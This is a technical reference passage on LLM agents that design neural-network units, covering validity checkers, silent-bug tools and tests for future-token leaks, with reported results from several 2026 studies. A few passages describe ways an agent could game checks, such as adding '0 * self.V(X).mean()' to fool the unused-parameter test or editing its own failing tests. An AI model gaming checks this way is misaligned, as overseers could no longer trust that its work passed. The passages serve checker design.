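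The choice of model had a larger effect on cost. Genesys drew a model at random for each role, and o1-preview was the coder half of the time. It was the most expensive option, and its designs scored no higher. Using GPT-4o as planner and o1-mini as coder, with either of them as observer, gave at least 30% more fitness per dollar than any other combination.

### Fine-tuning the model on its own networks

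Genesys tests the code a model writes without changing the model. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) changed the model by training it further on networks it had written. They used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model for writing code, and asked it for complete image-recognition networks with at most 500,000 parameters. The prompt never changed and contained no error messages, so any improvement had to come from the further training.

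Each cycle began with a batch of new networks. A network was valid if its code parsed, the network could be built, and a forward pass ran without an error, a much easier test than the one in Genesys. Khalid and colleagues trained every valid network for one epoch (a single pass over the data) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They kept those that reached 40% accuracy and were not near copies of earlier code. To find copies, they compared overlapping runs of ten code tokens and rejected anything with an estimated similarity above 90%. They then fine-tuned the model on the enlarged collection of networks and started the next cycle. Over 22 cycles, they added 455 new architectures to the original 849.

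The networks became much better. Average accuracy after one epoch rose from 28% to 49%, and the share of valid networks above the 40% threshold rose from one in 22 to 93%. Validity did not improve to match:

| Cycle | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid networks | 44.0% | 32.0% | 53.8% | 74.5% | 59.1% | 41.8% |

Khalid and colleagues write in their abstract that the rate "stabilizes at 50.6%". That figure is the average over all 22 cycles, and the last cycle was slightly worse than the first. They saw the same rise and fall on two other image collections, from 42% to 64% then down to 46% on CIFAR-100, and from 46% to 69% then down to 48% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They suggest that the model specialized in accurate architectures and lost some variety in how it wrote code. The training data may also have limited improvement. Every network in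 it was already valid, so the accuracy threshold changed which kinds of network the model saw but gave it no examples of what makes code fail.

The loop produced 455 new architectures with fine-tuning and one without it. However, the figures for the version without fine-tuning are identical to those of the first cycle, which had only 50 candidates. A fair comparison would have let the original model write as many networks as the fine-tuned one. The evidence that the novelty filter matters is stronger. Without the filter, the loop admitted 220 distinct architectures instead of 455, because near copies filled the collection.

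### Validity rates in other recent systems

One specific reason complete networks fail is that a small edit in one place requires matching edits elsewhere. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026), a language model edited the number of channels in image networks, which is how many values each layer passes on for every position. Few of its first 220 candidates were valid. If one layer outputs 80 channels instead of 64, the next layer has to accept 80, and any later step that adds this output to another layer's output needs 80 from both. Genesys units avoid most of this trouble because their interface is fixed, so some of the benefit of working unit by unit probably comes from that interface and not from saving calls.

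Differences of this kind make published rates hard to compare. Khalid and colleagues list their own rate of 50.6% valid beside roughly 75–85% for LEMONADE and about 98% for RZ-NAS, two other systems in which language models design networks. A high rate may reflect a stronger model, an easier test or less freedom to write new code. The module-rearranging system in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* restricts that freedom the most, because an algorithm chooses the general direction of each change and the language model settles only the remaining details.

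The nearest figure for a current frontier model comes from Liu and colleagues, who recorded 63 successful rounds out of 80 (79%) with GPT-6 Astra. The closest equivalent in Genesys is the 84.0% figure for design sessions, not the 92% for implementations. These rates don't show whether GPT-6 Astra writes better or worse code than o1-mini did in Genesys, because a round can also fail at the proposal or in training, and the two projects set different tasks. Testing whether a 2026 model still benefits from writing one unit at a time would require giving it the same 100 proposals and checker, then having it write the whole block in one condition and single units in the other.

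## Checking that a unit runs, trains and stays within budget

The Genesys checker first examines a unit's code without running it. It then builds the unit, runs it forward and backward, tests whether it is causal, and checks for parameters that do nothing. The last step is a short training run. This order saves computing time because the first tests can catch an error such as a missing bracket in a fraction of a second. Without the checker, validity fell from 92% to 30%.

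### Reading the code

The parser turns the program text into a syntax tree, the nested structure that Python builds before it runs anything. This step fails if the coder leaves a bracket open in the gated feed-forward layer, but it doesn't catch wrong names. `self.W3(gate * value)` parses even if the layer has no `W3`, and the error only appears when that line runs.

The format check compares the same tree with the rules for a Genesys unit. The ten-line `GatedFeedForward` class from the start of this reference would break them, because it inherits from PyTorch's `nn.Module` instead of the Genesys base class. The check also fixes some small mistakes automatically, such as a layer that the coder created without the required device or number type. It doesn't test what the unit computes, so a unit that returns X unchanged can still pass.

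### Building the unit and running it forward

Initialization creates the unit and its matrices. If the coder computes the gated layer's hidden size as `768 * 8 / 3`, Python returns the decimal number 2048.0, and PyTorch raises an error when it tries to build a matrix with 2048.0 rows. If the coder forgets to shrink the hidden size and writes 3072, there is no error. Later tests will probably miss the mistake too, because Genesys offsets a larger unit with fewer or narrower blocks.

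The forward pass sends a batch of token vectors through the block. If V returns 768 numbers per token while the gate has 2,048, the multiplication fails and PyTorch reports the two sizes. But this version runs:

```python
self.V = nn.Linear(width, 1, bias=False)   # should be hidden, not 1
...
gate * value    # (batch, length, hidden) * (batch, length, 1)
```

When one axis has size 1, PyTorch stretches it to match the other tensor, which is called broadcasting. The layer now multiplies the whole gate by a single number per token instead of forming 2,048 separate products. It is likely to pass every test in the sequence despite this fault, because the output still has the right shape, every parameter still receives a gradient, and the layer will train.

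### Gradients and unused parameters

The backward pass can fail even if the forward pass computed the right answer. Suppose the coder writes Swish by hand:

```python
s = torch.sigmoid(z)
s *= z               # overwrites the sigmoid's result
```

The result is correct, but the backward pass stops with an error because the second line has overwritten the original value of the sigmoid, which PyTorch needs to compute the gradient. Writing `s = s * z` instead avoids the error.

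Gradients can also be missing without an error. If the coder calls `.detach()` on the gate, PyTorch treats the gate as a constant. The backward pass still finishes because V and W₂ receive gradients, but W receives none and never trains. The search for unused parameters catches this, as it does when the code never multiplies by V.

To run a backward pass, a checker needs a single number to differentiate. Summing all the outputs is the obvious choice, but it fails for a unit that ends in a softmax, which scales its outputs so that they add up to 1. The sum is then constant and every gradient is zero. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, a library of checks for PyTorch models, gets around this by weighting the outputs oₖ with fixed random numbers wₖ:

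L = Σₖ ⟨oₖ, wₖ⟩, with wₖ drawn from a normal distribution

If a small change in a parameter changes any output, the gradient of L for that parameter is almost certainly not zero.

"Unused" is also hard to define. An agent could try to get V past the checker by adding `0 * self.V(X).mean()` to the output, which gives V a gradient of exactly zero. A checker could reject zero gradients too, but that would penalize a legitimate technique. Designers sometimes start a matrix like W₂ at zero so that a new layer adds nothing to the block at first, and W and V then get zero gradients on the first step. Gwardys therefore treats a missing gradient as a failure and an all-zero gradient as a warning. An older library, which requires every parameter to change after one training step, flagged 45 of 191 healthy models. False alarms like these matter more when an agent does the repairs, because the easiest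 repair may be to remove the zero start that the proposal specified.

### Ten steps of training

Finally, the checker trains the design for ten gradient steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss has to fall, and the overall size of the gradient must not explode. Training time and the number of arithmetic operations can be at most five times those of a reference GPT. Genesys measures the reference on the same machine, so a slow computer doesn't make a design look slow.

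The limits on running time and operation count catch different faults. A gated layer that loops over 1,024 tokens one at a time does the same arithmetic as one large multiplication, so its operation count looks normal. But it is far slower because the processor must do many small jobs in a row, and timing the layer reveals this. Counting operations reveals wasteful arithmetic that timing can miss at small sizes, where a fast processor gets through it quickly.

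A limit of five times the training time is generous. It allows for a new unit's code not having been optimized yet, but a design just under the limit would lengthen a 16-hour pretraining run to almost 80 hours if the ratio held at full size.

A falling loss is weak evidence that a unit works. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of C tokens its loss starts near ln C, or about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. The quickest way to lower the loss is to learn that some tokens are more common than others. The embedding and readout layers can learn this without the blocks. A typical block also adds its result to a copy of its input, so the token vectors reach the readout layer even if the unit is useless. Almost any block that doesn't destroy its input should therefore pass a test that only checks whether the loss falls.

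Ten training steps can't reveal an instability that takes thousands of steps to build up, or a memory that fails on long texts. They also don't show whether the new unit is better than the one it replaced. A sound design might fail the check if it learns slowly at first, because the variation in loss between batches can hide a small improvement.

### Which errors the checker finds

Among the designs that failed the checker, Cheng and colleagues found functional errors in 91.0% and format errors in 17.3%. These shares add up to 108.3%, so at least 8.3% of the faulty designs had both. Functional errors may be even more common, because the checker can skip the functional tests when a design has a serious format error.

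Most of the functional errors that Cheng and colleagues describe arose when the checker built the unit or ran its forward pass, often because tensor shapes did not match. Other functional errors involved causality or unused parameters. A frequent format error was declaring a child unit but never creating it in the parent's code. Other format errors were code that could not run, several units in one file, and missing arguments.

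Many of these faults produce an error message that a coder can use to fix them. The figures omit any faults that the checker doesn't detect. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crashes from silent bugs, which produce wrong behavior without an error. It points out that silent bugs have no universal test, because the correct result depends on the function, its inputs and how a program calls it.

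### Tests that the coder writes

The coder must supply at least one test with each unit, which could help fill this gap. The checker runs these tests before trying the unit inside the whole model, and the observer judges whether they cover enough.

A test of this kind is good at catching slips, such as a result with the wrong shape, but much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. For example, if the coder believes that Swish is another name for the sigmoid, it will use the sigmoid both in the layer and to compute the test's expected answer, so the test will pass.

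Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often language models' tests detect faults in the models' own code. They collected faulty solutions to Python tasks from five models, then asked the same models for tests. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code, after that code, detected about 14% of the faults. Tests from a fresh conversation that contained only the task description detected 25%. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code, so coverage doesn't explain the gap.

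Models shown both the description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models shown the code alone, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code. Asking them to reason step by step didn't close the gap either. Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults for being hard to expose, so both detection rates would be higher on ordinary faults. They also used mostly small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

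Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same pattern in 11 models tested on real bugs from Java projects. When given faulty code, the models wrote more tests that passed only if the code behaved wrongly, and fewer that exposed the bug. Replacing the code in the prompt with a description of its intended behavior reduced the problem, but adding the description while keeping the code was not enough.

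Genesys could easily have a separate model call write the tests from the proposal alone, because the proposal exists before the code. The coder would have to pass these tests and could not edit them. Under the actual rule, the coder can respond to a failed test by changing the test. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that discarding tests that fail on the current code can remove the ones that expose its defects.

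### Checks for silent errors

Some silent bugs violate rules that hold for nearly every model, so a program can check for them without using the proposal. Gwardys's library runs 18 such checks on a single batch. To evaluate it, Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into 191 models from architecture families that were not used to develop the library. An alarm counted as a detection only if the same model without the bug did not also trigger it.

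| Method | Silent bugs detected | Healthy models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One training step without a crash | 0% | 0% |
| Training on one batch for up to 100 steps | 22% | 0% |
| Older library (torchtest, 2019) | 40% | 24% |
| Monitoring 100 steps of training | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |

The monitor in this comparison checks for mostly the same symptoms as the Genesys trial, including exploding gradients and a loss that doesn't fall. It ran for ten times as many steps and still missed half of the bugs. The comparison is loose because some of the bugs, such as a learning rate of zero, couldn't occur in the code a Genesys agent writes. But it supports the suspicion that a falling loss is weak evidence that the code is correct.

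The library checks whether the sequences in a batch affect one another, which Genesys does not. It replaces one sequence with a copy of another and tests whether the outputs for the remaining sequences stay the same. Suppose a variant of the gated layer normalizes its gate with a softmax, and the coder writes `dim=0` instead of `dim=-1`. The softmax then runs across the batch instead of across the numbers in each gate. The code runs, every parameter trains, and no position uses a later token. But when the finished model receives a single sequence, the softmax has only one number to normalize, and every gate value becomes 1.

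Human programmers make this kind of mistake too. In GCViT, an image model in the widely used timm library, Gwardys found that the prediction for one image depended on the other images in the batch. The code used `repeat`, which turns 1, 2 into 1, 2, 1, 2, instead of `repeat_interleave`, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. As a result, parts of one image received information from another.

The checks take a median of one second per model. But Gwardys wrote both the tool and the bugs, and real bugs are harder to catch. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow, nine were silent bugs, and a tool that examines the model alone could catch only three of those. The others were in places such as the data handling or the accuracy calculation. This limitation is less serious for Genesys, where people wrote the training code and agents can't change it. In autoresearch, the agent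 may edit the whole training file, and such a tool can't catch most of what could go wrong there.

Other tools monitor the training run. TrainCheck, as Gwardys describes it, records runs known to be good, infers rules that always held in them, and tests new runs against those rules. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. Genesys could supply reference runs from trained parent designs, though the new unit may be meant to break a rule that held for its parent. *TTrace* (2025) covers training split across many processors. It found all 11 known silent bugs its developers tried it on, plus three new ones that Nvidia confirmed.

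### Property-based tests

An ordinary test compares the output for one input with an expected answer. A property-based test states something that must hold for every valid input and tries it on many generated ones. This suits a new unit, for which nobody has a list of correct outputs. For the gated layer, two properties follow directly from the formula:

```python
for _ in range(100):
    X = random_batch()                 # varying batch size and length
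    Y = layer(X)
    assert close(with_V_doubled(layer)(X), 2 * Y)
    assert close(with_W_zero(layer)(X), 0 * Y)
```

Doubling V must double the output, so a layer that ignores V fails this test. Setting W to zero must make the output zero, because Swish of 0 is 0. A layer that uses a sigmoid gate instead of Swish fails this second test, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. A layer whose V returns a single number per token passes both tests. The method detects only violations of the properties that someone wrote down.

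Language models are now fairly good at writing property-based tests. On *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 problems with bugs planted in Python libraries, the best agent found 83% of the bugs. Sixteen combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%, so it may be better to ask several models for properties than to rely on one. By design, however, every bug in the benchmark violates the library's documentation, and few proposals for new units are as precise as good documentation.

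Outside benchmarks, the main burden is sorting out false alarms. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent on 100 popular Python packages, and 56% of the agent's bug reports were valid. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried two such systems on ten larger programs, including deep-learning libraries. They filed 180 reports, and 44 of them repeated known bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23. An automated pipeline has no maintainer to dismiss a false report, so a wrong property could lead the coder to break a correct unit.

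### Shapes as types, and proofs

In ordinary PyTorch code, a shape mismatch causes an error only when the program reaches the line that combines the two tensors. In a language with shape types, the size of a matrix is part of its type. Multiplication takes a p × q matrix and a q × r matrix and returns a p × r matrix, and the compiler rejects mismatched sizes before the program starts. The drawback is that the compiler needs proof that two sizes are equal. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) gives an example in which the programmer must prove that m + k + m equals k + 2m.

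Shape types save little time for a small unit, because a forward pass quickly exposes most mismatches. They are more useful for catching unintended broadcasting, in which a tensor is automatically stretched to fit another. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a PyTorch-like library in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and makes stretching a tensor an explicit operation with its own type. The V that returns one number per token would not compile unless the coder wrote out the stretching, where a reader could see it.

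Lean also makes it possible to prove general facts about network code. George and colleagues prove that their backward pass computes the right gradient for any network built from supported operations:

backprop(G, x, ȳ) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ ȳ

Here ⟦G⟧ is the function that the network G computes, D⟦G⟧(x) is the matrix of its derivatives at the input x, and ȳ is the gradient passed back from the loss. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input, but it assumes that each operation has a correct derivative rule and that arithmetic is exact, whereas computers round numbers.

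In one experiment on a small neural controller, a step that took PyTorch about 0.015 seconds took TorchLean about 1,212 seconds with its exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. TorchLean covers only part of what PyTorch offers, so an agent that invents an unusual operation would first have to define it and prove its derivative rule. TorchLean's guarantee also doesn't cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors.

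The theorem also holds for a gated layer that calls the sigmoid instead of Swish, because the code can compute correct gradients for the wrong function. To rule out that mistake, someone would have to write the proposal's formula in Lean and prove that the code computes it.

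## Testing that a unit does not use future tokens

A leak is a fault that lets a unit use later tokens when the model predicts an earlier one. Most faults lower a design's score, but a leak raises it, so a search that selects for high scores also selects for leaks. The Genesys checker tests for leaks before pretraining by changing the later tokens and comparing the earlier outputs. This works well on simple leaks, but it misses others if the test sequence is too short, the change is too small, or the unit isn't active yet.

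### Why a leak looks like a discovery

Pretraining supplies whole texts, so the token to predict at position t is the input at position t + 1. A unit that moves information back by one position therefore gives the model the answer. Copying it is much easier than predicting it, so the loss falls quickly. The loss on held-out text falls too, because that evaluation also supplies whole texts. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a leak improves the numbers people use to choose between models. The problem appears when the model generates text, because the next token doesn't exist yet and the model has nothing to copy.

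A loss that drops almost to zero is suspicious. ASI-Arch, the agent system that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, automatically stops any training run with an abnormally low loss. But a weak leak of future tokens may lower the loss by only a few percent, and a better design can lower it by a similar amount. In Shazeer's experiment, for example, the gated feed-forward layer improved on the plain one by 2.4%.

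### A formal definition

Let a unit f turn the vectors X₁, …, X_L into the outputs Y₁, …, Y_L. It is causal if, for every position t and any two inputs X and X′,

X_s = X′_s for all s ≤ t  ⇒  f(X)_t = f(X′)_t

In words, no change to the inputs after t can change the output at t. For a smooth unit, this is equivalent to a condition on derivatives:

∂Y_t / ∂X_s = 0 for all s > t, at every input X

If Y_t doesn't depend on later inputs, these derivatives are zero. Conversely, if they are zero everywhere, Y_t has zero slope along the straight line between any two inputs X and X′ that differ only after t, so it has the same value at both.

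A test that computes gradients at only one input can miss a leak, because the derivative with respect to a future token must be zero at every input. Suppose the output at position 1 is X₁ + max(0, X₂ − 5). At X₂ = 0 the derivative with respect to X₂ is zero, but raising X₂ to 8 increases the output by 3.

Units that are causal in this sense stay causal when they run one after another, unless they pass information about future tokens through the shared dictionary Z. For example, a unit could store the mean of the whole sequence in Z without using it, and the same unit in the next block could read it. A test of a single block would miss this, so the test should cover at least two consecutive blocks.

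### The perturbation test

Cheng and colleagues test the definition almost literally. For every t from 1 to L − 1, their checker changes all the inputs after t and compares the first t outputs with the original ones. In outline:

```python
X = torch.randn(1, L, width)
Y = unit(X)
for t in range(1, L):
    X2 = X.clone()
    X2[:, t:] = torch.randn(1, L - t, width)   # new values after position t
    assert close(unit(X2)[:, :t], Y[:, :t])    # the first t outputs
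```

Take a unit that subtracts the mean over the whole sequence from every position, and let each token's vector be a single number. For the input (1, 2, 3, 6) the mean is 3, and the output is (−2, −1, 0, 3). Four tokens give three comparisons, here with arbitrary new values:

| t | Changed input | New mean | First t outputs before | First t outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 2, 3, 10) | 4 | −2, −1, 0 | −3, −2, −1 |
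| 2 | (1, 2, 5, 8) | 4 | −2, −1 | −3, −2 |
| 1 | (1, 4, 5, 10) | 5 | −2 | −4 |

The unit fails all three, which is consistent with its derivative. Y_t is X_t minus a quarter of the total, so ∂Y_t/∂X_s is −1/4 for every later position s.

In this example, the mean reveals the fourth token exactly. At position 3 the input is 3 and the output is 0, so a later layer that has both can recover the mean, 3. Attention can supply the sum of the first three inputs, which is 6. The fourth token is therefore 4 × 3 − 6 = 6, and this is the token the model should be predicting.

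Subtracting the mean of only the current and earlier tokens removes the leak. The output becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 3), and changing the last input from 6 to 10 changes only the last output.

The test can miss a unit's use of future tokens if the new values happen to leave the output unchanged. If the test at t = 2 had replaced 3 and 6 with 4 and 5, the mean would have stayed at 3 and the unit would have passed. Random values make this very unlikely. Reordering the later tokens would always let this unit pass, because order doesn't affect a mean.

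Kim and colleagues tried a check that shuffles the second half of a text and compares the loss on the first half. It missed 25 of 96 planted leaks. In 24 of these, information moved back by one position, and the check left out the only prediction that could have used a shuffled token.

### Units that work in chunks

Many fast alternatives to attention split a sequence into chunks, process the positions inside each chunk in parallel, and pass a summary of earlier chunks to later ones. If a unit uses chunks of 64 tokens and the test sequence has 32, there is only one chunk. The code that combines the summaries then has nothing to combine, so a mistake in it does not affect the test result.

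The test sequence must therefore be longer than a chunk, and one extra token may not be enough. With chunks of 64 tokens, a sequence of 65 puts only one position in the second chunk, so the test can't reveal a leak between positions in that chunk. Kim and colleagues had this problem with Zamba2, a model with chunks of 256 tokens, which showed no leak at length 257 but did at 320. For chunks of 64, a length of 200 would be safer, since it gives three full chunks and a partial one.

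Attention windows and convolution filters create similar thresholds. An agent can also add its own, for example by switching to a faster method for sequences above 512 tokens. Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking training code, therefore tests a range of lengths for each path that the code can take, plus one for short texts. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found 61 problems in established training frameworks, nine of which depended on sequence length. Most of those nine caused visible failures such as running out of memory, but a leak of future tokens wouldn't.

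### Statistics shared across positions

The mean in the four-token example was easy to catch because each token contributed a quarter of it. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, changing one number by 1 moves the mean by only about 0.0005, so a test that ignores differences below 0.001 will wrongly pass the unit.

Changing all the later tokens by large amounts makes a leak's effect on earlier outputs bigger. The tolerance can also be much smaller than programmers usually choose. In the four clean models that Kim and colleagues compared bit by bit, changing a later token left every earlier output exactly the same. Arithmetic precision still limits how weak a leak the test can detect. In one small model with a very strict threshold, they could trace leaks as weak as 10⁻¹⁰ of full strength to the right layer using 32-bit numbers, and 64-bit numbers lowered that limit to between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴.

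Small differences do not always mean a leak. Two other models, from the Granite and Jamba families, gave differences of about 0.00001. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with changes of increasing size. In Zamba2, the effect grew about 300-fold as the change grew 10,000-fold, as expected if information were leaking. In Granite the effect stayed nearly constant, and in Jamba it was either zero or about 0.000015. Kim and colleagues attributed the Granite and Jamba differences to rounding.

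Batch normalization can leak future tokens during training even if the unit passes a test in evaluation mode. In training, it rescales values with the mean and variance of the current batch, which in a language model can include later positions. In evaluation, it uses stored averages. To catch this leak, the unit must also be tested in training mode, with dropout (the random removal of values during training) switched off so that two runs on the same input agree.

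### Choosing the top tokens

Some units save work by scoring all the tokens and processing only the k highest. If k is 2 and the four scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the unit picks the first and third tokens. If a test raises the last score from 0.1 to 0.15, the choice and the first three outputs stay the same. If it raises the score to 0.8, the unit picks the fourth token instead of the third, and the third output changes. The third output therefore depends on a later token, even though its derivative with respect to the last score is zero both below and above 0.7, where the output jumps.

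A test can miss this leak even if it makes a large random change to a later token. Suppose a unit picks 16 of 1,024 tokens by score, and the scores are random and independent. Replacing one later token changes the choice only about 3% of the time, so a hundred trials on fresh sequences would have about a 96% chance of finding the leak. Replacing all the later tokens, as Genesys does, is far more effective because many scores change together. A tester can also force a different choice by copying a high-scoring vector into a later position.

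A test can also run the unit on the first t tokens alone and compare the result with its first t outputs on the full sequence. In the example, the first two tokens would both be chosen when run alone, but the second is dropped when the full sequence is run. This is close to how a model generates text, but the two runs may round numbers differently, so the comparison should allow small differences.

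The rule for separating leaks from rounding can misclassify a leak through a choice, because the leak's effect jumps once and can then stay flat, like the rounding error in Jamba. The size of the effect is a better clue, since dropping a token usually changes an output by far more than 0.00001. Kim and colleagues limit their method to faults that are present for every input and leave rare, input-dependent leaks to a different kind of search.

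### Units that are not active yet

A unit whose last matrix starts at zero outputs zero for every input, so it passes any causality test even if it uses future tokens once training begins. Filling all the parameters with random numbers before the test prevents this false pass.

Kim and colleagues nearly made a similar mistake with three Falcon-H1 models, which showed no difference at any layer. But when they planted 24 leaks in each model, the audit found none, because the models had loaded incorrectly and produced the same output for any input. Kim and colleagues then decided to report a model as clean only if the audit can find planted leaks in the same loaded copy. A checker for agent-written units could do the same by adding a known leak to each unit and confirming that the unit then fails the test.

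### Training on random text

A short training run can reveal a leak even if no one knows which input triggers it. *Kan Extension Transformers* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the target tokens within a batch and trains the model briefly. If perplexity (the exponential of the loss) still falls toward 1, the model must be getting the targets through an invalid route.

For a new unit, it is better to make the text itself random than to shuffle the targets, because a leak through the inputs carries the original next token, which is no longer the target after shuffling. If every token is drawn independently from C equally likely ones, no causal model can bring its average loss on fresh text below ln C. For a vocabulary of 16 tokens the limit is 2.77, and a loss clearly below it proves that the model has a leak. A loss at the limit is much weaker evidence that there is no leak, because the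 model may not learn to use a weak leak in a short run.

### The two-pass audit

Kim and colleagues designed their audit to be cheap enough for every model release. It runs a model on two sequences, x and x′, that differ only in the last token, and records the output h of every layer ℓ:

Δ_ℓ = max |h_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ(x′)|, over all positions except the last

The first layer where Δ exceeds 0.000001 is the one that leaks future tokens. Finding it takes at most half a second on an ordinary processor for a model with 135 million parameters.

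They tried the audit on eight released models, including ordinary transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids that combine attention with other mechanisms. They planted eight kinds of leak at three depths in each model, for a total of 192. Some leaks shifted the output back by one position, and others added the mean of the whole sequence, the average of the next four positions, or a running sum that started from the end. The audit found all 192 and identified the right layer every time.

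Inspecting the attention mask, the table that determines which positions attention may use, revealed none of the planted leaks. This was almost inevitable, because Kim and colleagues put the leaks in the layers' outputs and left the masks unchanged. The result confirms that a model with a correct mask can still leak, but it doesn't measure how well people spot a wrong one. The audit's perfect score also came under favorable conditions, because the leaks were strong and placed exactly where the audit measures.

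Simpler tests detect leaks equally well. On 96 of the planted leaks, comparing only the model's final scores detected every leak but couldn't locate any. A gradient check detected and located all of them but required a backward pass. Knowing which layer leaks is very useful in a finished model with dozens of layers. It matters less in Genesys, where the checker tests each unit as the coder adds it, so a new failure usually comes from the new code.

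Changing only the last token can miss a violation at some sequence lengths, although Kim and colleagues write that it is enough to expose any violation. For example, if a unit averages tokens in pairs and the sequence has five tokens, the fifth has no partner, so changing it affects nothing earlier. The Genesys test would catch this leak when it changed the fourth token.

### The error in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

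The first round of audits used 48-token sequences and found no leaks in the eight models. Kim and colleagues then read the code for six chunk-based models in transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running published models. Zamba2 and Nemotron-H combined their chunk summaries differently from the other four.

Let S_j be the summary of chunk j, and D_ij the fraction of it that should remain by chunk i. The unit computes these fractions from the tokens themselves, and D_ij is zero when j comes after i. Slightly simplified, the correct code and the faulty code compute

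correct: M_i = Σ_j D_ij S_j

faulty: M_j = Σ_i D_ij S_j

The correct version adds up what remains of the earlier chunks. The faulty one multiplies the same numbers but sums over the wrong index, so each chunk's memory depends on the fractions for later chunks, and therefore on later tokens. The first chunk is unaffected because its memory starts empty. Both versions produce one memory per chunk, so the shapes match and PyTorch reports no error.

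Tests on longer sequences confirmed the prediction. In Zamba2-1.2B, changing token 400 of 512 altered the model's scores from position 256 onward, by up to 0.011. In Nemotron-H-8B, the leak appeared once the sequence extended well into a second 128-token chunk, with differences of up to 0.74. Zamba2 leaked even with random parameters, so training had not caused the fault. Replacing the faulty lines reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models. The audit found no leak in the other four implementations, although for some of the released models Kim and colleagues could not confirm that it would have detected a planted leak.

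The error is in the plain PyTorch version, which runs when a user hasn't installed the faster specialized routines. Zyphra's model card, *Zamba2 1.2B*, permits using the plain version but advises against it because it is slower and uses more memory. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster routines. If those routines are correct and Zyphra and Nvidia trained with them, the leak didn't help either model during training. It would still affect anyone who uses the plain version to evaluate the models or train a new one. Kim and colleagues reported the Zamba2 error to the library's maintainers and proposed a fix.

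### Leaks by people and by agents

The faulty lines in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H are identical, down to the spacing, so someone probably copied them. Agents also reuse code. Genesys gives its agents code from published designs, and they can use units from earlier designs in new ones. A leak that gets past the checker could spread in the same way.

Kim and colleagues began their work after finding three leaks in their own hybrid model that ordinary training measurements had not revealed. In one, two alignment steps, each correct on its own, together exposed the next token. In another, custom attention code used neighbors on both sides of a position instead of only the earlier ones.

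A related fault in the transformers library's Qwen3.5 code could make the model's scores at a position depend on whether later tokens were part of the same call. According to the 2026 correction, *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, some layers discarded their memory of the earlier text whenever a call continued that text with more than one token. A test that always processes whole sequences from the start would miss this fault.

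These cases don't show whether people or agents produce leaks more often. Kim and colleagues audited about twenty models, which they didn't choose at random, and Cheng and colleagues mention causality among the difficult checks but give no failure rate. But agents produce far more designs. ASI-Arch trained 1,773 small ones. If only 1% of them had leaked, ranking by score would have moved those roughly 18 designs toward the top.

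The timing of the test therefore matters. ASI-Arch checks causal masking before training through code analysis and a language model's review. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar agent that examines masks and chunk structure, and it also describes additional causality tests. But Xu and colleagues applied their strict perturbation test only when they scaled up about 150 selected designs to 340 million parameters. By then, a leaking design could already have been a parent of other designs. The small-scale stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six per design. A perturbation test on a model that small should take seconds.

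## Checking that the code does what the proposal says

Suppose a proposal asks for a memory whose rate of forgetting depends on the text. At each position t, the unit keeps a fraction a_t of its old state h and adds the new input x:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + x_t, with a_t = σ(w x_t + b)

Here w and b are learned, and the sigmoid σ keeps a_t between 0 and 1. One word might make the unit keep nearly everything, while a full stop might make it forget. The coder was supposed to write the first of these lines but wrote the second:

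```python
a = torch.sigmoid(self.w(X) + self.b)   # proposed: a new decay at every position
a = torch.sigmoid(self.b)               # written: one learned decay for all positions
```

The second version should pass every test in the Genesys checker. It runs, returns the right shape and uses no later tokens. The coder deleted w, so no parameter is unused, and b receives a gradient. The loss falls during trial training. But this is a different design, because whether the decay depends on the input is much of the difference between RetNet and Mamba2, two of the five human designs that Genesys started from.

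### Three departures in one Genesys design

Cheng and colleagues print both the proposal and the code for VQH, one of the five best designs from their main run. The proposal describes a memory much like the one above, followed by a step that compresses the state and a second memory that works at several time scales. The code differs from the proposal in at least three places.

The coder had to depart from the proposal to make the output fit the interface. The proposal joins the outputs of all the time scales end to end, which with three scales gives a vector three times too wide, so the coder added a matrix to bring it back to the right width. The formula passes each new candidate state through a sigmoid, but the coder chose to use tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. Tanh is more common in such memories, so a reader might call this an improvement.

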